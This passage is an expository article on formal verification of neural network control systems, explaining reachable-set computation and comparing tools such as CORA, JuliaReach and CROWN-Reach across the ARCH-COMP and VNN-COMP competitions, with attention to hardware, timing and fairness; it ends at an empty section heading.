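# Comparing formal verification tools for neural network controllers: hardware, benchmarks and fairness

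## What the tools prove and where they are compared

A neural network control system is a physical system, such as a car, an aircraft or a robot, that takes its commands from a neural network. At regular intervals the network receives the system's measured state (positions, speeds, angles) and returns the next command. Training produces the rule that links state to command, and an engineer cannot tell just by inspecting the network what it will do in a state that training never covered. Simulation helps, but each simulation covers only one of infinitely many starting states. Formal verification tools aim to prove mathematically that the system stays safe, or reaches its goal, from every starting state in a stated set.

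Several research groups build such tools, and two yearly competitions run them on shared problems. ARCH-COMP has a category for networks that control a physical system, while VNN-COMP mostly examines networks on their own. Both publish answers and running times, but the times alone are a poor basis for ranking the tools, because a running time means little unless the reader knows what the tool proved in that time. This section therefore follows one proof from start to finish.

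### One proof from start to finish

Of the twelve problems that Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, set out, adaptive cruise control is the easiest to picture. One car follows another, and a network controls the acceleration of the car behind, the "ego" car. Control engineers call the physical part of such a system, here the two cars, the plant. Three numbers describe each car: its position x, speed v and acceleration a. They change according to

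x′ = v,  v′ = a,  a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

where the prime marks a rate of change and c is the commanded acceleration. The terms −2a + 2c make the car's actual acceleration follow the command with a lag of roughly half a second, and the last term is air drag.

The controller is a small network of five layers with 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the ego car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. It samples the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its command constant in between.

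At time zero the lead car's commanded acceleration drops to −2 m/s². In the initial set, the lead car is 90 to 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 m/s, the ego car is 10 to 11 metres along it at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and neither is accelerating, so the gap starts between 79 and 100 metres. The specification requires that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds' travel at the ego car's current speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 m/s. This leaves plenty of room, since an ego car that held 30.2 m/s would still have about 67 metres in front of it after five seconds. The proof therefore has to rule out extreme behaviour anywhere in the initial set, such as the network accelerating hard towards the braking car, but it does not have to establish that the network brakes well.

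A tool does this by working with the whole initial set at once rather than a single starting state. It tries to follow the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in at a given time from any start in the initial set. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure as a loop over control periods.

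In each round, the tool first turns the current set of states into a set of network inputs and carries it through the network layer by layer. The activation functions are the main difficulty, since the weighted sums inside a layer cause little trouble. A ReLU neuron, a very common kind, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the input z can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. The tool can replace the ReLU with the line 0.5z + 0.25 and an error band of 0.25 on either side, which contains the true output for every z in the range. After making such a replacement at each neuron that needs one, the tool obtains a range of accelerations that includes every command the network could issue from any state in the set.

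The tool next computes how the plant moves. Because the command stays constant for 0.1 seconds, the tool can treat it as a seventh state variable with a rate of change of zero, and pass the combined set to a differential equation solver that works on sets instead of points. The solver returns one set for the instant 0.1 s and another for the whole interval from 0 to 0.1 s. The safety check needs the interval set because the gap could fall below the limit and recover between two readings.

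The set at 0.1 s becomes the starting set for the next round, and fifty rounds cover the five seconds. The tool then compares the fifty interval sets with the specification. If no state in any of them has too small a gap, the proof is complete for every starting state. In some other benchmarks, the system must reach a goal, so the entire computed set must lie inside the goal at some time within the allowed window.

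### Why the computed sets swell

The sets in this procedure are approximate. Kochdumper and colleagues note that the exact output of a ReLU network with v neurons can consist of up to 2ᵛ separate convex pieces, which is about 10³⁰ for the cruise controller's hundred neurons. The plant is also an obstacle to exactness. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) point out in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that for nonlinear systems, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

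Tools therefore compute over-approximations, which are sets guaranteed to contain the true reachable set, usually with some excess. The same holds for systems that move in discrete steps. For these systems, the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that a tool can treat the network and plant as a single function, bound its output over a set of states, and feed the result back in for the next step.

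The excess from one round may be tiny, but the next round starts from the inflated set, and this feedback makes a careless calculation much worse. Take a toy system with one state x between −1 and 1, where the controller's command is u = −x/2 and the next state is x + u, so x halves at each step. If the tool records only that x lies between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, it loses the link between them. It then has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.5, a pair that can never occur, and the next set runs from −1.5 to 1.5. After fifty rounds the true state is practically zero, but the computed range extends past 600 million on both sides, so a controller that stabilises the system appears to make it diverge.

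Schilling and colleagues describe this loss of dependencies as the main reason one cannot simply connect a good network verifier to a good solver for differential equations. Each hand-over requires converting one kind of set into another, which loses part of the link between state and command, and the error accumulates quickly (the wrapping effect). Tools still fail this way in practice. On a spacecraft docking benchmark in 2026, simulations from CORA, one of the competing tools, looked stable, but its computed set exploded over the 40-second horizon. The number of rounds also seems to matter. A benchmark that balances a pole on a cart has a control period of 0.02 seconds and runs for ten seconds, or 500 rounds, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency stops most tools.

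To reduce the error, a tool can either use shapes that keep more of the dependencies or split the initial set into smaller boxes and run the whole analysis on each. Smaller boxes give smaller errors, but the amount of computation multiplies with every dimension that the tool splits.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A tool's verdict on a problem is "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Verified" means that the computed sets satisfy the specification, and hence the real system does too. "Falsified" means that the tool has found a concrete starting state from which the system breaks the specification. "Unknown" means that the tool has shown neither. This can happen when the computed set overlaps with the unsafe states, because the overlap may consist entirely of states the real system never enters.

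So an over-approximation by itself can verify a specification but cannot falsify it. In a double pendulum benchmark from 2026, CORA returned "unknown" for one of the two controllers after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified the same instance in 67 seconds by splitting the initial set into 225 boxes, and JuliaReach verified it in 825 seconds with 72 boxes. The controller therefore met its specification, and CORA's "unknown" reflected only the precision of its analysis in that run. For the other controller, which has a different specification, all three tools returned "falsified". CROWN-Reach simulated a run from the corner of the initial set where all four state variables equal 1.3, and the run left the safe region, so the pendulum does violate that specification.

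A verification tool is sound if it never reports "verified" when the specification can be violated, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. A tool can be both when it checks a network on its own. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared exact and over-approximating methods on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, checking one safety property on each. The fastest over-approximating method took 3 seconds in total and proved the property for two networks. A tighter one took 52 seconds and proved it for 29. The exact method, which is sound and complete, took 1,371 seconds and reached a definite answer for all 45. Exact methods are not available when the network controls a nonlinear plant in a closed loop, so tools for that case are sound but not complete, and they search for counterexamples separately.

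That search is usually quite simple. In the same paper, Tran and colleagues analysed a harsher version of the cruise control problem, in which the lead car brakes at −5 m/s². Whenever the computed set showed a possible violation, NNV simulated the system from 1,000 random starts. The verdict was "unsafe" if any run violated the rule and "unknown" otherwise. CORA usually simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if none of them fails. It also re-checks a failing run with set-based analysis, because ordinary simulation has numerical errors.

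A method that is sound on paper may not be sound in code, because computers round their calculations. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024) say in a footnote to *immrax* that their toolbox did not bound rounding errors at the time. These errors are usually tiny, but a strict proof would have to account for them.

### How five tools represent sets

The tools differ mainly in the shape they use to store a set, because the shape determines which dependencies are preserved after a round. In the toy system above, a tool can store x = α and u = −0.5α, with one shared factor α between −1 and 1, instead of two separate ranges. Then x + u = 0.5α, and the set shrinks as it should. A zonotope extends this idea to many dimensions. It consists of a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1.

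CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, uses polynomial zonotopes, which can curve because they also allow powers and products of the factors. For the ReLU neuron with inputs from −1 to 1, the curve 0.25(z + 1)² gives an error band half as wide as the straight line does. Kochdumper and colleagues report that their method was faster than the other tools on all but two of their control benchmarks, but they took the other tools' times from earlier publications.

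JuliaReach tracks the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that contains the remaining error. Schilling and colleagues found a restricted type of zonotope that can be converted exactly into a Taylor model. They also keep the Taylor model of the state from one round to the next and replace only the part for the command, which loses less information at each hand-over. With this method, JuliaReach became the first tool to successfully analyse all the problems in one ARCH-COMP edition.

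CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, is built on the university's network verifier α,β-CROWN. It bounds the network's output between linear functions of the input and combines these bounds with Taylor models for the plant. Its developers have not yet published the details, but *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar combination and explains why it is useful. Pushing linear Taylor models forward through a network approximates each layer in isolation, so the errors add up. CROWN works backwards from the output and takes the later layers into account, which often gives much tighter bounds for moderately more computation.

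The Georgia Institute of Technology's immrax instead turns a plant with n state variables into a larger system of 2n equations (twelve for the cruise control problem), one for the lower and one for the upper bound of each variable. A single run of this larger system bounds every run of the original. The method is very fast, but plain intervals give loose bounds. A newer method, from *Parametric Reachable Sets Via Controlled Dynamical Embeddings* (2025), replaces the box formed by the intervals with a polytope whose faces turn with the flow of the system.

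NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses star sets. These resemble zonotopes, except that the factors must satisfy linear inequalities instead of each ranging freely from −1 to 1. Tran and colleagues say star sets preserve the relation between plant state and command when the plant is linear. For nonlinear plants, NNV uses CORA's zonotope analysis, and Schilling and colleagues object that switching between the two representations loses dependencies again.

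### Two competitions with different aims

ARCH-COMP belongs to the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems. Its category for neural network controllers, AINNCS, began in Montreal in 2019 with three tools (NNV, Sherlock and Verisig) and five benchmarks. According to *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019), the participants decided against a ranking because the problems were too diverse and the category was new. The policy has stayed, although the category is no longer new. Sasaki and colleagues write that the goal is "not to rank the results" but to show the breadth of existing solutions, and they concede that the choice of benchmarks may suit some tools better than others.

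The 2026 edition, the eighth, had four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. NNV was absent. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025. Each benchmark is a group of related instances, and an instance is one system with one specification. CORA has results for 23 instances and immrax for six. The first three authors, Samuel Sasaki, Ben Wooding and Taylor Johnson, are researchers at Vanderbilt, and the other ten each develop one of the four tools. One of those ten, Tobias Ladner of the CORA team, also built the server that runs the submissions. The tools are therefore compared largely by their own developers, in what the organisers call a "friendly competition".

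VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, started in 2020. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists "fair and objective comparison" as a purpose of the competition, along with common tool interfaces and bringing the field together. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the number of teams and benchmarks rose between 2020 and 2022, that the networks and specifications became larger and more complex each year, and that the organisers moved to standard file formats and automated evaluation.

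*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports on the latest edition. Eleven teams entered 13 tools by mid-July 2026, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and an extended track added six benchmarks with 245. The organisers publish an overall ranking, based on points for correct answers and a heavy penalty for wrong ones. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 points and Vibecheck, a new tool, came second with 2,278.6. NNV finished fifth and CORA sixth. The report's nine authors work at universities and research institutes in Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and six of them also belong to a competing team.

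The two events test different things, even where the same tool enters both. VNN-COMP is mainly open-loop. In a typical instance, the tool must determine whether any input in a given set can make a network's output violate some condition. That corresponds to the first half of one of the fifty rounds in the cruise control proof, with no plant and no accumulated error. One VNN-COMP benchmark does concern the stability of a controller for a small drone, but its designers approximated the drone's physics with a second small network so that the whole question fits the open-loop format. A high rank in VNN-COMP is still evidence about only one component of a closed-loop tool, and the toy system shows how badly good components can perform together.

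The vocabulary also differs. VNN-COMP specifications describe what a counterexample would look like, so "unsat" (no such counterexample exists) means "verified" and "sat" means "falsified".

### What a comparison consists of

All four tools in ARCH-COMP 2026 verified the cruise control benchmark. The published times are 0.12 seconds for immrax, 0.49 for JuliaReach, 2.92 for CROWN-Reach and 3.18 for CORA. These times would make immrax about 26 times as fast as CORA, but several things need checking before that figure is repeated.

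In its current form, immrax cannot model sample-and-hold, so it analysed a car whose network updates the command continuously, a different system from the one the other three tools analysed. JuliaReach's developers chose its error tolerance and polynomial orders for this benchmark, and the CORA team likewise tuned its parameters for each benchmark. Running all four tools on the same machine makes their times easier to compare, though the machine may not suit every tool equally well. The times also depend on whether they include start-up, compilation, or perhaps a batch of random simulations run before the proof begins. All four tools returned "verified", but the value of that result depends on whether each tool is sound.

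Scoring comes last, though ARCH-COMP awards no scores. VNN-COMP's current rules give no bonus for speed, so four correct answers within the time limit would have tied.

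## Whose computer the tools run on

Sasaki and colleagues ran all four tools on the same hardware to get the 2026 cruise control times. ARCH-COMP did not do this before 2023, and VNN-COMP does not do it now. Published comparisons follow one of four hardware policies, and each keeps something different constant.

| Policy | Same for every tool | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own machines | The problems | Processor, memory, operating system |
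| Times copied from earlier papers | The problems, and tuning by each tool's own developers | The machine and the age of the result |
| One shared server | The machine | How much of the machine each tool can use |
| Machines of equal rental cost | The price of an hour's computing | The type of machine |

The best policy depends on what the reader wants to know. An engineer with a fixed cloud budget may well prefer to compare tools at equal cost, while a researcher comparing two algorithms would rather see them run on the same machine.

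### Developers' own machines

Four teams took part in ARCH-COMP in 2022, and each timed its own tool on its own computer. Three of the tools were CORA, JuliaReach and NNV. The fourth was POLAR, a C++ program that follows both the network and the plant with Taylor models. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, list the machines in an appendix:

| Tool | Processor | Memory | Operating system |
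|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | Intel Core i7-10610U, 1.80 GHz | 32 GB | Ubuntu 22.04 |
| CORA | Intel Core i7-11800H, 2.30 GHz | 64 GB | Windows 11 |
| NNV | AMD Ryzen 9 5900X, 3.70 GHz, 12 cores | 64 GB | Windows 10 |
| POLAR | Apple M1, 3.2 GHz | 8 GB | macOS Monterey |

They warn that readers have to "factor in the computational power of the processors used" and the efficiency of each tool's programming language. This advice is sound but hard to follow, because JuliaReach ran on a low-power laptop chip and NNV on a desktop chip, and nobody measured how much faster the desktop chip is at this kind of work. The clock rates are a poor guide, because Intel's figures are base rates, which the chips exceed when conditions allow, while Apple's 3.2 GHz is a maximum.

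The warning about programming languages deserves less weight. CORA runs only in MATLAB, so MATLAB's speed affects every run. Correcting for the language makes sense only when comparing algorithms rather than tools.

Hardware can't explain some of the 2022 differences in runtime. On cruise control, NNV took 18.6 seconds on what was probably the strongest of the four machines, while CORA took 2.6 seconds, POLAR 1.9 and JuliaReach less than one. Running the other three tools on NNV's desktop would most likely have widened the gap. The case is even clearer for TORA, in which a rotating weight has to steady a cart on a spring. With the ReLU controller, CORA took 11 seconds and JuliaReach 34 minutes, and no two laptops of similar age differ in speed by a factor of 180. But POLAR and CORA could easily switch order on cruise control if they ran on the same machine.

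### Times copied from earlier papers

A paper that presents a new method can also take its rivals' times from earlier publications. Kochdumper and colleagues did this for the closed-loop tests of their polynomial zonotope method, which they built into CORA. They ran their own method on a quad-core 2.9 GHz Intel i7 with 32 GB of memory. According to a footnote, the other times come from three papers: one by Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe for JuliaReach and an older tool called Sherlock, one on Verisig 2.0 for three further tools, and one on POLAR. The footnote doesn't list the hardware used, so the table may well combine times from four different machines.

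They copied the rivals' times because they wanted results for which each tool's developers had "tuned the algorithm settings by themselves". This is reasonable, since someone who has never used a tool may pick poor settings and make it look slow. The same paper applies a different standard of fairness to networks on their own. For these, they also copied the rivals' times, from VNN-COMP's published results, but ran their own method on the competition's machine "for a fair comparison". A paper can therefore copy times and still compare tools on equal hardware if the earlier machine is known and available.

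The missing hardware details matter less when the gap between tools is large. On a simple model of a car (the unicycle benchmark), the table gives 3 seconds for polynomial zonotopes, 93 for JuliaReach and 526 for Sherlock. If two ordinary computers differ by a factor of two or three on such work, the 31-fold gap between polynomial zonotopes and JuliaReach still reflects mainly the tools and their settings. On TORA with a ReLU controller, polynomial zonotopes take 13 seconds and Sherlock takes 30, a gap that a difference in hardware could explain.

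Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, instead ran POLAR-Express (the successor of POLAR) and six rival tools on one computer with a six-core 2.20 GHz Intel i7 and 16 GB of memory. Tools that can use a graphics processor had access to an Nvidia GTX 1050 Ti. But Wang and colleagues also chose the rivals' settings, which Kochdumper and colleagues wanted to avoid.

The two papers overlap on a version of cruise control whose network has three layers of 20 tanh neurons. Assuming that the instances are identical, the times in seconds compare as follows:

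| Tool | Kochdumper and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CORA (polynomial zonotopes) | 2 | 3.7 |
| POLAR | 312 (copied) | 4.5 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 1,512 (copied) | 1,980 |

The 4.5 seconds is the running time of POLAR-Express on a single thread, which Wang and colleagues describe as exactly the same as POLAR for networks without ReLU neurons. CORA and Verisig 2.0 were both slower on Wang's computer, so a faster machine cannot explain why POLAR's time fell by a factor of almost 70. Different settings or later changes to POLAR's code must account for most of the speedup.

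This weakens the case for copying published times. POLAR's own developers published the 312 seconds, so the figure came from people who knew how to tune the tool, yet it made POLAR look 156 times slower than CORA. In the later comparison, the two tools took nearly the same time. A copied time shows what a tool's developers had achieved by the date of their paper, and it may be badly out of date even if the hardware matches.

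### One server for everyone

ARCH-COMP changed its policy in 2023. All tools ran that year on a server with a 64-core AMD EPYC 7742 processor, 995 GB of memory and Ubuntu 22.04, according to *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2023). Each tool came as a Docker image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs, so the operating system was uniform as well. The teams also had to submit their tools before anyone wrote the report, so that others could repeat the results. In 2026 the server evaluated submissions automatically and gave the teams immediate feedback.

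Running all the tools on the same machine removes the largest source of doubt, but it does not affect them all equally. JuliaReach proves the TORA specification for the ReLU controller by splitting the initial set into 240 boxes. Its developers note that these analyses are independent and could run in parallel, but they ran them one after another, which took 1,491 seconds on the new server, or about 6.2 seconds per box. With 64 cores, JuliaReach could analyze the boxes in four rounds, ideally taking about 25 seconds in total. CORA took 25 seconds on this instance and NNV took 22. Using the whole machine might therefore almost eliminate JuliaReach's 60-fold deficit in the results table, although in practice cores that share memory rarely reach the ideal speedup.

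Whether the published 1,491 seconds are "fair" depends on the purpose. A JuliaReach user running the developers' own script that year would have waited that long. The figure is also more useful for measuring how much computation the method needs than the elapsed time of a run spread over 64 cores. But comparing it with the time of a tool that does spread its work across cores is misleading unless the numbers of cores each tool kept busy are given.

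Graphics processors (GPUs) raise the same difficulty in a sharper form. A GPU performs one operation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits a tool that has to push many boxes through the same network. The specification of the 2023 server does not list one. Of the four tools in the 2026 edition, at least three can use a GPU for some of their work:

- CROWN-Reach can move the bounding of the network to the GPU and process many boxes in parallel, but it computes its Taylor models for the plant on the CPU.
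- immrax is written in JAX, a Python library that can compile the same program for a CPU or a GPU.
- CORA pushes batches of sets through a network on a GPU in VNN-COMP, as Ladner and colleagues report, but Sasaki and colleagues mention no GPU when they describe its closed-loop analysis.

If CROWN-Reach and immrax had no GPU, they may be faster than their 2026 times suggest. The difference would vary by instance. A GPU might considerably speed up CROWN-Reach's 225-box proof for the double pendulum, depending on how much of the time went into the Taylor models. It would probably help little with a single box and a network of a hundred neurons, because starting a task on a GPU takes a fixed amount of time. Even if the server has a GPU, a Docker container can use it only if the operator grants access. A results table should therefore state for each tool whether a GPU was available and whether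 the tool used it.

### Machines of equal cost

VNN-COMP deals with GPUs by letting each team choose. The organisers rent the computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and offer three types, which Ladner and colleagues describe as equal in cost:

| AWS type | Virtual CPUs | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | none |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

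In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5 machine with the A10G, three ran on the m5 machine without a GPU, and none ran on the p3. This is probably because the g5 has four times as many virtual CPUs as the p3 and more system and GPU memory.

The policy compares what tools can do on a given hourly budget. The organisers don't have to decide how many CPU cores a GPU is worth, because they use the rental price. The comparison is realistic because people who rent computers face the same choice. But Amazon sets its prices for all its customers, and a price change would alter which hardware counts as equal even if the tools stayed the same. A laboratory that already owns a GPU also doesn't pay hourly rent for it.

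The machines also come as fixed bundles, so choosing one with a GPU can mean getting fewer CPUs. NNV ran on the g5 machine, with 32 virtual CPUs instead of the 64 it could have had. Only one of its methods, which gives probabilistic guarantees, uses the GPU, and the rest run on the CPU, but NNV still finished fifth.

Tools on the g5 machine took the first eight places. This does not show that the GPU caused the ranking, because the three tools on the CPU machine were not typical. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline, SobolBox mainly searches for counterexamples, and nnenum entered only 12 benchmarks. Measuring the GPU's effect would require running one of the leading tools on both machine types.

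VNN-COMP gives no points for speed, so the machine affects the score only when it determines whether a tool finishes before the time limit. Some limits are tight enough for this to happen. A sentence classification benchmark allows 20 seconds per instance. The limit for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 aircraft collision avoidance networks, is 116 seconds, whereas the original verification runs on those networks took from seconds to days.

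### The change of machines in 2023

ARCH-COMP kept the same benchmarks and specifications when it moved to the shared server, so the results for 2022 and 2023 look like a natural experiment on hardware. These are the times in seconds for seven instances:

| Instance | CORA 2022 | CORA 2023 | JuliaReach 2022 | JuliaReach 2023 | NNV 2022 | NNV 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2.6 | 5.7 | under 1 | 0.5 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
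| TORA, ReLU | 11.4 | 25.0 | 2,040 | 1,491 | no proof | 22.0 |
| TORA, ReLU and tanh | 12.4 | 15.2 | 2 | 1.5 | 4,620 | 2,149 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 11.4 | 12.2 | 7 | 5.2 | no proof | 4,074 |
| Unicycle | 3.9 | 12.7 | 93 | 60.9 | no proof | no proof |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 0.8 | 6.2 | 11 | 5.3 | 23.4 | 43.3 |
| Quadrotor | 3,943 | 358 | no proof | no proof | no proof | no proof |

JuliaReach became faster on most instances, while CORA and NNV mostly became slower. These results are consistent with the changes in hardware. JuliaReach had moved from a low-power laptop to a faster machine, while NNV had moved from a fast desktop to a server chip with many cores, each probably slower than a desktop core. On the cruise control benchmark, CORA's time more than doubled and JuliaReach's lead over it grew.

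But the tools had changed too. Hardware cannot explain the quadrotor result, because CORA became 11 times faster there while it slowed down elsewhere. In 2022, CORA approximated one layer of the quadrotor's network with quadratic polynomials to get a tight enough set. A year later, it used a new scheme that refines the approximation automatically. On the double pendulum, which violates its specification, CORA's 2022 time covers only the random simulations that found the violation. The 2023 time also includes a set-based check of the failing run, and this check took 5.6 of the 6.2 seconds. NNV had new methods for both the network and the plant, and with them it proved two TORA instances that it had failed to prove the year before.

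Even the times for CORA's simulations, the simplest step in its procedure, changed in opposite directions. They rose from 0.4 to 3.1 seconds on TORA with the ReLU controller but fell from 1.0 to 0.5 seconds on a single pendulum. A difference in processor speed alone cannot explain both changes. Either something else changed, such as the number of simulated runs, or start-up costs and timing noise distort these short measurements.

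JuliaReach's results are the closest to a controlled experiment, because its developers report the same error tolerances, polynomial orders and numbers of boxes in both years. The tool sped up by a factor of about 1.4 on the three TORA instances, 1.5 on the unicycle, 2 on the less robust double pendulum, and 3 on a benchmark that controls the orientation of a rotating body. The single pendulum took half a second both times. Part of this spread comes from rounding, because most of the 2022 times are reported in whole seconds.

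A tool's code can change even when its settings stay the same, and the same code can run at a different speed under a new compiler version. In 2026 JuliaReach's developers explained that recent versions of the Julia compiler had significantly slowed their existing programs, and that this was partly why they had reworked their Taylor model libraries. So the factor of 1.4 to 3 is at best a rough estimate of how much the new server sped up JuliaReach.

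A proper test needs at least one run that the competition did not publish, namely the 2022 version of each tool, with its 2022 settings, on the 2023 server. The overall change then splits into two factors:

new code on new machine ÷ old code on old machine
= (old code on new machine ÷ old code on old machine) × (new code on new machine ÷ old code on new machine)

The first factor in the product measures the effect of the hardware and the second the effect of the code. CORA's cruise control time rose from 2.58 to 5.70 seconds, a factor of 2.2, but the published figures don't separate the two effects. If the old version took 4 seconds on the server, the hardware would account for a factor of 1.55 and the new code for 1.43. If it took 8 seconds, the hardware would have slowed CORA by a factor of 3.1 and the new code would have made it 1.4 times as fast.

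A fourth run, with the new code on the old machine, would show whether the hardware affects both versions equally. It may not, for example if the new version uses more cores. Docker makes such experiments much easier than they were in 2022, because an organiser who keeps every year's images can rerun them whenever the server changes.

### Why one speed factor is not enough

Measuring how much faster one machine is than another and scaling all running times by that number corrects for hardware only if all the tools use the machine in the same way.

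Suppose machine A has 8 cores and machine B has 64, but each core of B is half as fast. A serial tool, which uses one core, and a parallel tool, which divides its work perfectly among all cores, each take 60 seconds on A. On B, the serial tool takes 120 seconds. The parallel tool takes 15 seconds, because it runs four times as fast with eight times as many cores at half the speed.

| | Machine A | Machine B | B's time × 0.5 | B's time × 4 |
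|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial tool | 60 s | 120 s | 60 s | 480 s |
| Parallel tool | 60 s | 15 s | 7.5 s | 60 s |

The serial and parallel tools take the same time on computer A, but on computer B the parallel tool is eight times as fast. Multiplying the times from B by 0.5 gives the serial tool's time on A, but only an eighth of the parallel tool's. Multiplying them by 4 gives the parallel tool's time on A, but eight times the serial tool's. No single factor can correct both times, because it multiplies them by the same number and leaves their ratio at eight.

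Real tools lie between these extremes, and where they lie depends on the problem. Wang and colleagues timed POLAR-Express on one computer with one thread and with twelve, and reported the time spent on the network and the plant separately. Only the network part uses the extra threads. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, the network part fell from 809 to 317 seconds while the plant part stayed at around 200, so the total dropped from 1,007 to 529 seconds, a speedup of 1.9 times. Even unlimited cores could not have brought the total much below 200 seconds. On a small system with two state variables and a ReLU network, using twelve threads slowed the tool from 0.17 to 0.62 seconds, because managing them took more time than it saved.

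### Possible remedies

One remedy is to run a few reference programs on every machine, each testing a different part of the hardware. A serial program, one that uses all cores and one that uses the GPU would give three speed ratios instead of one. These ratios can give a plausible range for a tool's time on another machine, though not a corrected time. In the example above, a tool that takes 60 seconds on A should take between 15 and 120 seconds on B, unless it relies on a resource that the reference programs do not test, such as a large memory. If two tools' ranges do not overlap, their order is probably correct, but most close results would overlap. For networks on their own, SuperSimple could serve as one of the programs, since it runs on a CPU or a GPU and needs no licence, although its author built it to find out how many instances simple techniques can solve. A closed-loop counterpart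 would also need a set-based solver for differential equations.

Running every tool on two types of machine gives more direct evidence. If the tools rank in the same order on a many-core server and on a machine with a GPU, the ranking does not depend on the choice between them. Where the order changes, readers learn which hardware suits which tool. This would be expensive for VNN-COMP. Its time limits for 2026 add up to 147.5 hours, so 13 tools that attempted everything and used all the time allowed would occupy rented machines for over 1,900 hours, and a second machine type would double that. For ARCH-COMP, a second machine type should be affordable even with failed attempts, because the times of CORA, JuliaReach and NNV for the instances they decided in 2023 add up to less than three hours.

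A comparison can also report the cost per solved instance, which is the hourly price of the machine times the hours used, divided by the number of instances solved. This puts all machines on one scale and includes the price of a GPU even when the tool leaves it idle. On its own, it favours tools that attempt only easy problems. At 3 dollars an hour, a tool that solves ten easy instances in ten minutes costs 5 cents per instance. A tool that solves the same ten and ten hard ones in five hours costs 75 cents per instance, although it is clearly more capable. The figure is meaningful only when it is limited to instances that both tools solve or reported alongside the number solved. It also leaves out software licences. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and several other VNN-COMP entrants use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

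In 2026, VNN-COMP published its evaluation platform as open-source software. Any team can now install it on its own server and run the same benchmark procedure inside a Docker container. Ladner and colleagues say the main reason was the expense of testing every submission on AWS, and they add that the platform will make it easier to leave AWS altogether. They acknowledge that this assumes every team has access to a server.

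The platform standardises the procedure, but a time from a laboratory server is still not comparable with one from AWS. Anyone with two computers can now use the platform to run the same version of a tool on both, or two versions on the same computer. Runs like these were missing when ARCH-COMP changed machines. ARCH-COMP would need its own version of the platform for its closed-loop problems, since the existing one runs VNN-COMP's benchmarks.

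## What a measured running time contains

Two running times are comparable only if the clock starts and stops at the same points. A verification tool first has to start, load its libraries and perhaps check a licence or compile its code. It may then look for a counterexample by simulation, split the initial set, compute the reachable sets, check them against the specification and draw plots. ARCH-COMP publishes one running time per tool for each instance, and each tool's developers largely decide which of these steps that time includes.

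Each team in the ARCH competition decides what its running time includes, because it writes the script that measures it. Abate, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that every team submits a script that runs each instance, and that the competition uses this script to measure running time and memory. They consider both measures secondary to whether a tool can solve interesting problems. In a forum thread on CPS-VO, the website that hosts the ARCH community, participants tentatively agreed on five fields for the common results file (tool, benchmark, instance, verdict and computation time), none of which records what the time includes.

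### One running time taken apart

JuliaReach took 0.49 seconds on cruise control in 2026. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)*, a page of the tool's documentation, contains a full script for this benchmark with the same error tolerance and polynomial orders as in the competition. Its printed output shows where the time goes:

| Step | Seconds | Part of the total analysis time? |
|---|---|---|
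| Load packages and network, define the problem | not timed | no |
| Warm-up run over two control periods | not timed | no |
| Compute the reachable sets for five seconds | 0.391 | yes |
| Check the specification | 0.029 | yes |
| Remainder | 0.082 | yes |
| Simulate sample runs | 4.836 | no |
| Draw plots | not timed | no |

The remainder probably comes from printing messages. The warm-up run suppresses them, so the timed run is the first to execute the printing code. When the script then analysed a second controller, the remainder shrank to 0.0002 seconds. About a sixth of the first total of 0.503 seconds therefore seems unrelated to verification.

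The simulations affect the total far more. Leaving them out is reasonable because they only add sample runs to the plots, but including them would have raised the total to 5.3 seconds. With that time, JuliaReach would probably have finished behind CORA and CROWN-Reach on this benchmark instead of well ahead of them.

Running the whole suite can take much longer than its published times suggest. JuliaReach's *ARCH2025 AINNCS* (2025), the package for reproducing that year's results, gives an upper limit of two hours for running everything "with a reasonable internet connection". JuliaReach's reported times for that year add up to 45 minutes. The other 75 minutes have to cover downloads, compilation, warm-up runs, simulations, plots and slower computers.

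### Compilation while the program runs

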